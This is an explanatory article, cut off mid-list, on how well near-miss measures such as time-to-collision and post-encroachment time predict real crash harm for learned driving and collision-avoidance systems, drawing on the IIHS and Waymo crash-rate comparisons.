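# The validity of near-miss measures as evidence of real danger in learned safety systems

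## Why safety is measured by near misses

Near-miss measures record how often vehicles or aircraft nearly collide, and how close they come. Road engineers have used them since the late 1960s to find dangerous junctions. Developers now also use them to judge and tune systems that learn to avoid collisions, from automatic brakes to driverless taxis. Because a near miss harms nobody, its value as evidence depends on how strongly it is linked to the collisions, injuries and deaths that people want to prevent, and the strength of that link can vary by setting.

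People measure safety by near misses because serious crashes are rare. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts deaths on American roads in 2025 at 36,640, which is only 1.10 per 100 million miles of driving. The miles in this rate are the exposure, meaning the amount of activity over which events are counted. Exposure can also be measured in hours of driving or encounters between road users. Crash counts should be compared with exposure because a fleet that doubles its mileage will have roughly twice as many crashes even if it drives just as safely.

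### How much driving it takes

Suppose a developer wants to show that a driving system causes fewer than $r$ deaths per mile, and that its fleet has had no deaths so far. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate $r$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

If a system drives $3/r$ miles without a death, its developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below $r$, because a system with a true rate of $r$ or worse would have had at most a 5 percent chance of a record that clean. For the 2025 rate, the required distance is $3/(1.10 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 273 million miles. That full-year rate is a fairer benchmark than the newer figure for the first half of 2026, because the first half of a year usually has a lower death rate than the second. In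 2025 the rate was 1.05 deaths per 100 million miles in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter) gives the 2026 half-year rate as 1.02, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles.

Medical researchers call this shortcut the rule of three. If none of $n$ patients suffers a given side effect, the upper 95 percent limit on its probability is $3/n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that before interpreting a count of zero, one should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm. This caution also applies to roads.

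*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. It also calculates the distance needed when failures do occur, which is the more realistic case.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
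|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than this, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that this is still too few for the company to report fatal crashes separately.

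Even the zero-event distance understates how much driving the method requires. A system exactly half as deadly as the average human driver would have only about a 22 percent chance of driving 273 million miles without a death, since $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$, so it would usually fail the test despite being safer. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, whereas developers revise their software all the time.

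Nobody could pick out a modest safety improvement from national death counts alone, either. Potter reports that NHTSA has just postponed its standard for automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles by two years, and expects it to prevent 362 deaths once fully phased in. That is about 1 percent of the 2025 toll, which is smaller than the toll's declines of 4.0, 4.3 and 6.7 percent in the past three years.

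Near misses are attractive because statistical precision depends on the number of events, not the number of miles driven. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, estimating a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 events of any kind. If a certain near miss happened once every 1,000 miles, a hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour would record 96 of them in about 38 hours.

### Terms and formulas

The events counted in those 38 hours are a surrogate measure, which is frequent and easy to record and stands in for a rarer harm. That harm is the target outcome, such as collisions, injuries or deaths per unit of exposure. A near miss is an event without contact that meets a stated rule for being close to a collision. The rule usually consists of a measure and a threshold, the value beyond which an event counts.

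Some studies use "near-crash" or "traffic conflict" to mean a near miss. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) instead describes a hierarchy in which conflicts are a subset of ordinary interactions, and near misses are the conflicts severe enough to deserve review.

Most near-miss measures use simple kinematics. For example, one car may follow another in the same lane, with the follower travelling at speed $v_F$, the leader at speed $v_L$, and a gap $d$ between them.

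- Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until the two would touch if both kept their present motion: $\text{TTC} = d/(v_F - v_L)$. It exists only while the follower is the faster car.
- Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just avoid the collision. If the leader holds its speed, the follower must shed the speed difference within the gap, so $a_{\text{req}} = (v_F - v_L)^2/(2d)$. Many papers abbreviate it as DRAC.
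- The brake threat number (BTN) is required deceleration divided by the most the vehicle can achieve: $\text{BTN} = a_{\text{req}}/a_{\max}$. Above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.
- Headway is the time the follower needs to cover the gap at its own speed: $d/v_F$.
- Post-encroachment time (PET) is for paths that cross. If one road user leaves a spot at time $t_1$ and another reaches it at $t_2$, then $\text{PET} = t_2 - t_1$.

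In this example, the follower drives at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the leader at 15, with 20 metres between them, and neither driver reacts. The maximum braking is 7.06 m/s², the limit that *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) uses in its tests of automated vehicles.

| Time elapsed | Gap | TTC | Required deceleration | BTN | Headway |
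|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 2.0 s | 2.5 m/s² | 0.35 | 0.80 s |
| 1.0 s | 10 m | 1.0 s | 5.0 m/s² | 0.71 | 0.40 s |
| 1.3 s | 7 m | 0.7 s | 7.1 m/s² | 1.01 | 0.28 s |

Time to collision (TTC) falls steadily, but required deceleration rises faster and faster because it is inversely proportional to the gap. After 1.3 seconds, braking by the follower can no longer prevent the collision, although TTC is still 0.7 seconds.

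Whether this event counts as a near miss, and when, depends on the threshold. *Assessing Surrogate Safety Measures using a Safety Pilot Model Deployment Dataset* (He, Qin and colleagues, 2018) cites thresholds of 1.5 seconds for a severe conflict and 4 seconds for the border between safe and uncomfortable driving. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, sets its thresholds at 1.0 second for a near miss and 0.5 seconds for "unsafe". In the example, the follower would cross the 0.5-second threshold only after braking could no longer prevent a collision.

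The formulas also assume that the leader keeps its current speed. If the leader in the first row were braking at 3 m/s², the cars would collide after 1.6 seconds instead of 2.0. A variant called modified TTC accounts for such accelerations. If both cars were driving at 25 metres per second only 5 metres apart, TTC would be undefined and required deceleration would be zero, but the headway of 0.2 seconds would leave the follower almost no time to respond if the leader braked.

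The table omits PET because the cars share one path. If a turning car clears a crosswalk at 12.0 seconds and a pedestrian reaches the same spot at 13.2, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Nobody can know that value until the pedestrian arrives, so Salah and colleagues treat observed PET as a monitoring tool. TTC is available during the encounter, so a vehicle can act on it.

### Systems that learn to avoid collisions

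A learned safety system gets its avoidance behaviour or risk estimates from fitting to data or from computer optimisation, rather than from rules engineers wrote individually. One example is automatic emergency braking with learned perception. A neural network trained on labelled images classifies the shape ahead as a pedestrian or a shadow, and a fairly simple rule, often based on a measure such as time to collision (TTC), may then determine when to brake. Only the perception is learned, but a mistake there can make the system brake late or not at all.

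More of the behavior is learned in an automated driving policy, the software that turns what the sensors detect into steering and speed. Developers may train it on recordings of human driving, improve it by trial and error in simulation, or both, so it can learn how much room to leave a cyclist without anyone writing a rule for it.

The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X issues advisories to climb or descend based on a table of scores that a computer calculated in advance. For each combination of relative position and speed, the computer scored the possible advisories using a probabilistic model of how encounters develop, with a heavy penalty for a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time).

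Some systems only estimate risk. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) trains a network whose artificial neurons fire when danger is high. Its inputs include inverse headway and inverse time to collision (TTC), so larger values mean greater risk. These surrogate measures are therefore inputs to the system as well as a way to check it.

An engineer can read a hand-written braking rule and work out when it will act, but can do this only partly, at best, with a trained network. The case for the network's safety therefore relies heavily on measured behaviour, and most of the behaviour that can be measured comes from events in which nothing was hit.

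### Three uses that need different evidence

By definition, the crash rate equals the near-miss rate multiplied by the crash-to-near-miss ratio, the number of crashes per near miss:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \text{near misses per mile} \times \text{crashes per near miss}.$$

Counting near misses determines only the first factor on the right-hand side. How much one must know about the second factor depends on what the count is used for.

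The oldest use of near-miss counts is finding dangerous places. Salah and colleagues point out that misjudged gaps or hidden crossings can persist at a junction for years before they cause enough crashes to show up in statistics. If one junction has 200 near misses a year and another has 100, the first is more dangerous unless its ratio of crashes to near misses is half that of the second or less. An agency deciding where to spend money can therefore tolerate a good deal of error in the ratio, as long as the ranking of sites stays mostly correct. The natural way to test this use is to compare many sites. A study by He and colleagues did this in Washtenaw County, Michigan, comparing measures computed from vehicle data on each stretch of road with its record of rear-end crashes.

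Comparing two versions of a system is more demanding, because the ratio of crashes to near misses may differ between them. If a software update halves near misses and the ratio stays the same, crashes also halve. If the ratio doubles, crashes do not change, and if it triples, they rise by half. A correlation across junctions cannot show which of these happened, because the ratio may be steady from place to place and still shift when the software changes. A developer needs evidence from similar past updates that the change in near misses came with a corresponding change in harm.

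Developers can also train a system to reduce a near-miss measure. Most research still computes these measures after the fact, but Salah and colleagues describe a smaller, growing body of work that feeds them into controllers as live signals and constraints. Optimisation then favours any behaviour that lowers the measure. If a system is penalised for every event with a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds, it gains as much by stretching an event from 1.4 seconds to 1.6 as by removing one of 0.3 seconds, and the mild event may be far easier to fix. Data collected before training cannot establish how the measure will relate to harm afterwards, because training changes the mix of events. The evidence has to come from the trained system, or from a good causal account of why lowering the measure should lower the harm.

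### From roadside observers to instrumented cars

Conflict counting began as a way to find dangerous places. In the late 1960s, engineers at General Motors developed a procedure in which observers at an intersection recorded brake lights and sudden lane changes as signs that a driver had acted to avoid a collision. Highway agencies adopted the method because a few days of observation produced more events than years of accident records. Its weakness was that it relied on the observer's judgement. Countries developed their own techniques, with different definitions of a conflict.

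Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed measuring danger by time to collision (TTC), the time left until two vehicles would collide, instead of relying on judgement. An analyst could then place each encounter on a continuous scale by its lowest TTC. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at signalised intersections, traces a second measure, post-encroachment time (PET), to work by Cooper in 1984. Both measures required someone to extract positions and speeds from film, which kept samples small for a long time.

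Instrumented vehicles removed that limit. In two American studies, the 100-Car study and the larger SHRP2 Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and recorded everyday driving, including crashes and near-crashes. The Safety Pilot in Ann Arbor, which supplied He and colleagues' data, equipped around 3,000 vehicles with radios that broadcast speed and position ten times a second. Two months of those messages fill more than 400 gigabytes. Automated vehicles routinely carry such sensors. *Behavioral Safety Assessment, Part II* now grades these vehicles partly on PET and gives any collision a PET of zero, which puts crashes and near misses on a single scale, much as Hayward proposed for human drivers.

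## What counts as real danger, and how it is recorded

Nobody can check a near-miss measure against danger without first defining danger. The usual definition combines the probability of a collision with its severity. If collisions come in kinds $k$, which differ in speed, angle and the people involved, then

$$\text{harm per mile} = \sum_k (\text{collisions of kind } k \text{ per mile}) \times (\text{chance that one of them causes the harm}).$$

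The harm might be any injury, a serious injury or a death, and the choice can decide which of two systems looks safer.

Estimates of the second factor come from injury-risk curves, which statisticians fit to records of past crashes. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted a set for NHTSA using American crashes from 2010 to 2015. The curves predict an occupant's injuries from delta-V, the change in the vehicle's velocity during the crash. For a frontal crash with a delta-V of $D$ miles per hour, the chance of death is

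$$p(D) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,9.0422 - 0.1571D}}.$$

Suppose system A has 400 frontal crashes per 100 million miles, all with a delta-V of 10 mph, while system B has 100, all at 40 mph. With one occupant at risk in each crash, Wang's formulas give these results:

| Per 100 million miles | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 400 | 100 |
| People with any injury | 138 | 87 |
| People with serious injuries or worse | 1.9 | 38 |
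| Deaths | 0.23 | 6.0 |

System B has a quarter of the crashes and over a third fewer injuries, but 26 times as many deaths.

The sum must also include people outside the vehicle under test. If a two-tonne car runs into the back of a stationary one-tonne car at 30 mph and the two move on together, the heavy car loses 10 mph and the light one gains 20. On Wang's curves, the chance of serious injury is 0.5 percent in the heavy car and 1.2 percent in the light one. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines such risks by treating the two injuries as independent once the speeds are known, which makes the chance of at least one serious injury $1 - (1 - 0.0047)(1 - 0.0116)$, or 1.6 percent, most of it in the struck car. The imbalance is greater with cyclists. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), which draws on German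 crash records, notes that collisions with bicycles almost never cause severe injuries inside the car.

### Injury risk and impact speed

For pedestrians, the usual predictor of injury is the vehicle's impact speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over. The risk of serious or fatal injury reached 10 percent at 24 km/h and 50 percent at 49 km/h. The risk of death reached 10 percent at about 50 km/h and 50 percent at 68 km/h. In their model for serious injury, each additional 10 km/h multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

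A system that brakes from 49 km/h to 24 km/h before hitting a pedestrian cuts the chance of serious injury by about four fifths, but a crash count does not reflect this reduction.

The risk of serious injury depends on the height of the vehicle's front end as well as its speed. Monfort and Mueller estimated that, between 24 and 56 km/h, the risk rose from 9 to 52 percent for a vehicle with the front-end height of a median passenger car, and from 11 to 91 percent for one with that of a median pickup. Their American risk curves reach a given risk at speeds 20 to 40 percent lower than recent German curves do, and Monfort and Mueller suspect that taller vehicles account for much of the difference.

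Injury curves reflect the flaws in the crash records used to fit them. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so Monfort and Mueller reweighted theirs to match national figures. Wang's sample came from crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. At a delta-V of zero, the frontal formula still gives an 18 percent chance of injury, which is clearly too high for a scraped bumper. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses Wang's rear-end curve for "any injury" only up to 85 km/h. Slightly above that speed, the formulas give a higher probability for a moderate-or-worse injury than for any injury.

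### Faults in the crash record

Crash counts are measurements too, and each depends on a reporting rule. American drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if the damage exceeds a set amount, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many do not report even then. Waymo cites NHTSA research by Blincoe and colleagues (2023), which estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. For crashes with only property damage, Waymo's safety page gives 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another.

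Companies that operate automated vehicles follow a much stricter rule. Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required them to report crashes, which at first included almost any physical contact. In June 2025 the agency relaxed the rule for minor crashes. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a company must now report property damage likely to exceed $1,000, and smaller damage only if its vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved. A drop in reports after that date could reflect the new rule instead of better driving. The agency said that reports of "fender benders" had rarely given it anything to act on. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because doing so would add to the burden on companies.

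The federal reports lack exposure data as well. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so readers cannot use the published counts to rank the companies. For driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, the counts also depend on how manufacturers learn of crashes. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

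Comparisons of crash rates can mislead when the rates count different things. Waymo points out that American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles in crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet with an average crash rate look about 70 percent more dangerous than human drivers.

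### The IIHS study of automated vehicles

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which tried to make the two kinds of record comparable. The study began with 1,692 federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then removed incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a human was driving the automated vehicle, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736 crashes.

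Three raters read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its door. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22 percent of the total. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68 percent of the "yes" cases, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the rest.

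Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so only its crash rate could be calculated. Its cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 64 crashes in the "yes" and "maybe" groups, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the rate was 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers.

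The comparison depends heavily on how the crashes were coded. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, so the raw reports would have made them look almost twice as crash-prone as human drivers. Counting only the 25 definite "yes" cases would give 0.50 per million miles. Still, the true rate would equal the human rate only if the coders had wrongly rejected about 139 of 308 minor crashes. That many errors seem unlikely, given the check against police involvement.

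| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is based on only two crashes, so the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Austin had the highest crash rate of Waymo's cities but the lowest injury rate, because neither crash injured anyone.

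The human figures also vary, probably because of differences in reporting. Drivers in Phoenix had nearly twice as many recorded crashes per mile as drivers in San Francisco, but their rates of injury crashes were almost equal, at 1.33 and 1.27. Arizona's lower damage threshold may partly explain the gap in recorded crashes. If so, some of Waymo's larger advantage in Phoenix comes from police there recording more minor human crashes.

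### Objections and replies

The mileage comes from Waymo, which chose to publish it. Its rival Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that the coders considered reportable or possibly reportable, but nobody outside Cruise can calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Companies with worse records have less reason to volunteer their mileage, so Waymo's result cannot be generalized to the industry. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this and call for mandatory mileage reports by month and location. Anyone can download Waymo's mileage and crash list and repeat the calculation, but they cannot verify the mileage.

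A second difficulty is the mix of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not calculate separate crash rates for each speed limit because nobody had mileage broken down that way. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' related complaint that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

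Waymo tries to adjust for location by giving more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. With this weighting, its human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, five times the IIHS figure for the wider urban area, although part of the gap comes from a correction for unreported crashes. The adjustment is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes, but it does not account for time of day, and a slow street can still share a benchmark with a faster one nearby.

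The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so a system could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a system safe, but they defend the average as a fair description of how people actually drive. Waymo makes a similar case and adds that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. In insurance records covering 25 million miles, its fleet had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, almost the same as the 92 percent reduction against all cars. This comparison only partly answers the objection, because people driving newer cars are not necessarily sober.

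Injury counts can also understate danger when a car is empty, because nobody inside can be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty vehicle. Of the other 33, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown injury outcome. If the same share of all 64 had done so, Waymo would have had about 0.58 such crashes per million miles, still about two thirds below the comparable human figure. Waymo also notes that its cars' airbags deploy even when the cars are empty, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

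Together, these objections limit the claim more than they overturn it. IIHS president David Harkey describes Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). Insurers want more evidence before they change their prices, and *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that their trade group, NAMIC, is asking for claims data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes.

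### Minor crashes are surrogates too

Waymo's latest figures cover its first 271.3 million driverless miles. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate number, Waymo and expected for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 183 and 1,024 |
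| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 80 and 437 |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 3 and 58 |

Austin, where the IIHS study had found no advantage, now has 21 million miles and an injury-crash rate 84 percent below the benchmark.

If the aim is to prevent deaths, a minor crash is also a surrogate measure, and often a weak one. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Such contacts may provide some evidence of how well a car estimates its own width, but they provide little direct evidence of the risk of death.

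Injury crashes are closer to the outcome, but they would also have been a poor predictor of serious crashes. The human-driver benchmark implies about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes predict about ten serious ones, but the company had about three. The benchmark corrects injury crashes, but not serious ones, for under-reporting. Without that correction, the prediction would be higher and the gap wider.

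A difference in the kinds of crash probably explains some of this. Collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 39 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but 8 percent of Waymo's. Front-to-rear collisions, which were relatively mild in Wang's data, make up 17 percent of the crashes expected of human drivers and 48 percent of Waymo's. The ratio moved in Waymo's favour here, but it would move the other way for a system like B in the first example, which crashes rarely but at high speed. A count of minor crashes would then understate the danger.

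Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record.

### Outcomes alone, or leading measures as well

Some people would judge automated vehicles only by recorded harm. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, comes close to this view in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. He argues for consistent data over millions of miles and against reacting to "a single viral video, isolated incident", or a general impression that the cars are unsafe. He objects to anecdotes rather than systematic near-miss counts, but the same reasoning applies to near misses, at least until someone has shown that they are associated with injuries. A company that chooses its own near-miss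 measure and threshold can also choose ones that make its cars look safer.

In 2018 the research organisation RAND proposed a framework for measuring automated-vehicle safety that separated "lagging" measures, such as crashes and injuries, from "leading" measures, which describe driving before any harm occurs. RAND wanted both, because a regulator that waits for enough crashes to reveal a fault learns about it only after people have been hurt.

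Waymo's figures show how long that wait could be. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about 0.011 per million. If a software update doubled that rate, the fleet would still have an 80 percent chance of no serious crash over its next 10 million miles, compared with 90 percent if the update had changed nothing. Engineers watching only serious injuries would almost certainly miss the change. Waymo pools its software versions because splitting the miles would leave too few events in each group. Its record therefore describes a mixture of past versions rather than the version it will run next.

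Waymo relies on both kinds of evidence. It uses simulation, testing and a written safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, then uses the crash record to check whether that process worked. The main disagreement is over how much weight a leading measure should carry before such a check is possible. Crash outcomes should take precedence in judging a fleet that has driven far enough, but they are not available for software that has yet to be released. Airbag deployments offer a partial compromise because they are more frequent than serious crashes, with about 80 for every three at Waymo, and, unlike police reports, do not depend on a driver deciding to call.

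## What a near-miss threshold captures and what it misses

Before any crashes occur, a near-miss count is useful evidence only if its threshold selects encounters that could easily have ended in a crash. A common threshold, a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds, does this inconsistently because the braking needed at a given TTC depends on speed.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle that is stationary or moving away at a steady speed. If the closing speed is $\Delta v$, the gap is $d = \Delta v \times \text{TTC}$, and putting this into the formula for required deceleration gives

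$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d} = \frac{\Delta v}{2\,\text{TTC}}.$$

At a fixed TTC, the required deceleration is therefore proportional to the closing speed. The table applies this to a stationary obstacle at a TTC of 1.5 seconds, with the same maximum braking of 7.06 m/s² as before.

| Closing speed | Gap | Required deceleration | Impact speed if full braking starts at once | Impact speed if it starts a second later |
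|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 7.5 m | 1.7 m/s² | no collision | no collision |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² | no collision | 20 km/h |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 22.5 m | 5.0 m/s² | no collision | 39 km/h |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 30 m | 6.7 m/s² | no collision | 58 km/h |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 37.5 m | 8.3 m/s² | 35 km/h | 76 km/h |

A count of events below 1.5 seconds gives the top and bottom rows the same weight. In the top row, the driver can brake gently, or wait a second and still stop. In the bottom row, braking alone can no longer prevent a collision. If the obstacle is a pedestrian and the driver takes a second to react, the impact speed is well above 68 km/h, the speed at which Monfort and Mueller put the risk of death at 50 percent.

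A threshold on required deceleration would remove this fault. A limit of 3 m/s² corresponds to a TTC of 0.8 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 4.2 seconds at 25 m/s. But the threshold still ignores reaction time and shares some of TTC's other limitations.

### Encounters that the measures misjudge

A near-miss threshold based on time to collision (TTC) or required deceleration misses the danger of tailgating at equal speed, because TTC is infinite and required deceleration is zero until the leader slows down. If two cars are travelling 5 metres apart at 25 m/s when the leader brakes at 7.06 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, they collide about 1.2 seconds after the leader starts braking, with a speed difference of about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

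Slow manoeuvres produce the opposite error. A driver edging towards a car-park pillar at walking pace (1.4 m/s) has a TTC of 0.7 seconds from a metre away. Most thresholds would class this as a severe conflict, yet braking at 1 m/s² is enough to stop in time. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives slow following and low-speed lane clearances as examples of controlled behaviour that an indicator may flag, even though such behaviour provides little information about crashes. Adding a distance limit does not help much. *HERMES* labels two vehicles as being in serious conflict only if their TTC falls below 1.5 seconds and they come within 3 metres of each other. Slow, deliberate passes easily meet both conditions, and the distance limit excludes a fast approach that ends 4 metres short of contact.

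A near miss is hardest to capture when neither the car nor the driver detects the pedestrian. If someone steps out from behind a van and the car's sensors miss them, the car has no distance or speed from which to calculate a time to collision. If the driver misses them too, there is no hard braking to record either. The car may pass half a metre from the pedestrian without anything unusual appearing in its record.

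Databases of near-crashes can have the same gap. In the SHRP2 study of everyday driving, researchers found most near-crashes by searching for signs such as hard braking. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, reconstructed 38 of these near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in front of the driver. In their simulations, 14 of the 38 would have ended without contact even if the driver had done nothing. An inattentive driver in one of those 14 would have escaped by luck, and the search would probably have missed the event. Olleja and colleagues suspect that the search more often misses drivers who notice a hazard early and slow down gently, but nobody knows how many events of either kind it misses.

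### How the cut-off changes the count

Any cut-off turns a continuous measure into a yes or no. A cut-off of 1.5 seconds separates encounters at 1.49 and 1.51 seconds, which are practically identical, and groups encounters at 0.2 and 1.49 seconds together. Two junctions with 100 near misses each will look equally dangerous even if one junction's events cluster at 1.4 seconds and the other's at 0.3.

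The usual threshold values are largely conventions, and they determine the labels from which networks learn about danger. *HERMES* takes its 1.5-second limit from work by Hydén in 1987 and a looser limit of 3.0 seconds from Hayward's 1972 paper. Of the 33,221 pairs of road users in its data, 5.8 percent meet its criteria for a serious conflict and another 9.7 percent meet only the looser ones. *HERMES* merges the two groups to train its network, which makes the group of "conflicts" almost three times as large as the serious ones alone. *hia-gat* (2026), which predicts conflicts on freeways, uses nine different threshold settings. The strictest TTC limit, 0.5 seconds, labels only about 5 to 14 percent of cases as risky.

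Even when a threshold is fitted to data, its value depends on what it is for. Al-Haideri and colleagues modelled drivers at a roundabout as a mixture of routine and defensive driving, and found that the probability of defensive driving changed fastest at a time to collision (TTC) of about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds. When they used a version of TTC that includes acceleration and curvature, some of the thresholds came out at an implausible 34 seconds. They suggest, tentatively, that drivers cannot judge so complex a quantity, though the method itself may be unstable. Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, set their threshold to include every hard-braking event in a sample, and arrived at 4.5 seconds. That is at least four times the roundabout threshold, and neither value marks the point at which a crash becomes likely.

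*PRISA* (Bang, Abubakr and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice matters. The team recorded ten minutes of traffic at a junction in Chattanooga, Tennessee, using roadside lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They also analysed a few minutes of public data from two other intersections. Each figure below counts the moments, sampled five times a second, when a pair of vehicles was under the cut-off.

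| TTC cut-off | Chattanooga, total | Chattanooga, per 100 frames | Intersection 2, per 100 frames | Intersection 3, per 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 169 | 5.6 | 18.3 | 14.0 |
| 1.0 s | 753 | 25.1 | 38.7 | 43.3 |
| 1.5 s | 1,190 | 39.7 | 56.9 | 66.7 |
| 2.0 s | 1,553 | 51.8 | 72.0 | 86.8 |

Raising the cut-off from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds adds 31 percent to the Chattanooga count, and lowering it to 1.0 removes 37 percent. The total also depends on whether moments or pairs of vehicles are counted, since the 1,190 moments come from 257 pairs.

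The choice of cut-off can also change how intersections rank. Intersection 2 looks worse than Intersection 3 at 0.5 seconds but better at every higher cut-off. The recordings lasted only about four minutes each, so they cannot establish which intersection is more dangerous, but an agency using a single cut-off would miss the reversal. Publishing counts at several cut-offs, or the whole distribution, takes almost no extra work once the measurements exist.

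### Six measures on the same events

If TTC has such obvious faults, a better formula might fix them. Lu and colleagues tested this with 85 rear-end events from the 100-Car study, of which 84 were near misses and one was a crash. They grouped the events by how the drivers had braked, which gave 28 high-risk events with harder braking and 57 milder ones. They then compared TTC with five other measures:

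- DRAC, their version of required deceleration, which leaves out the factor of two in the denominator;
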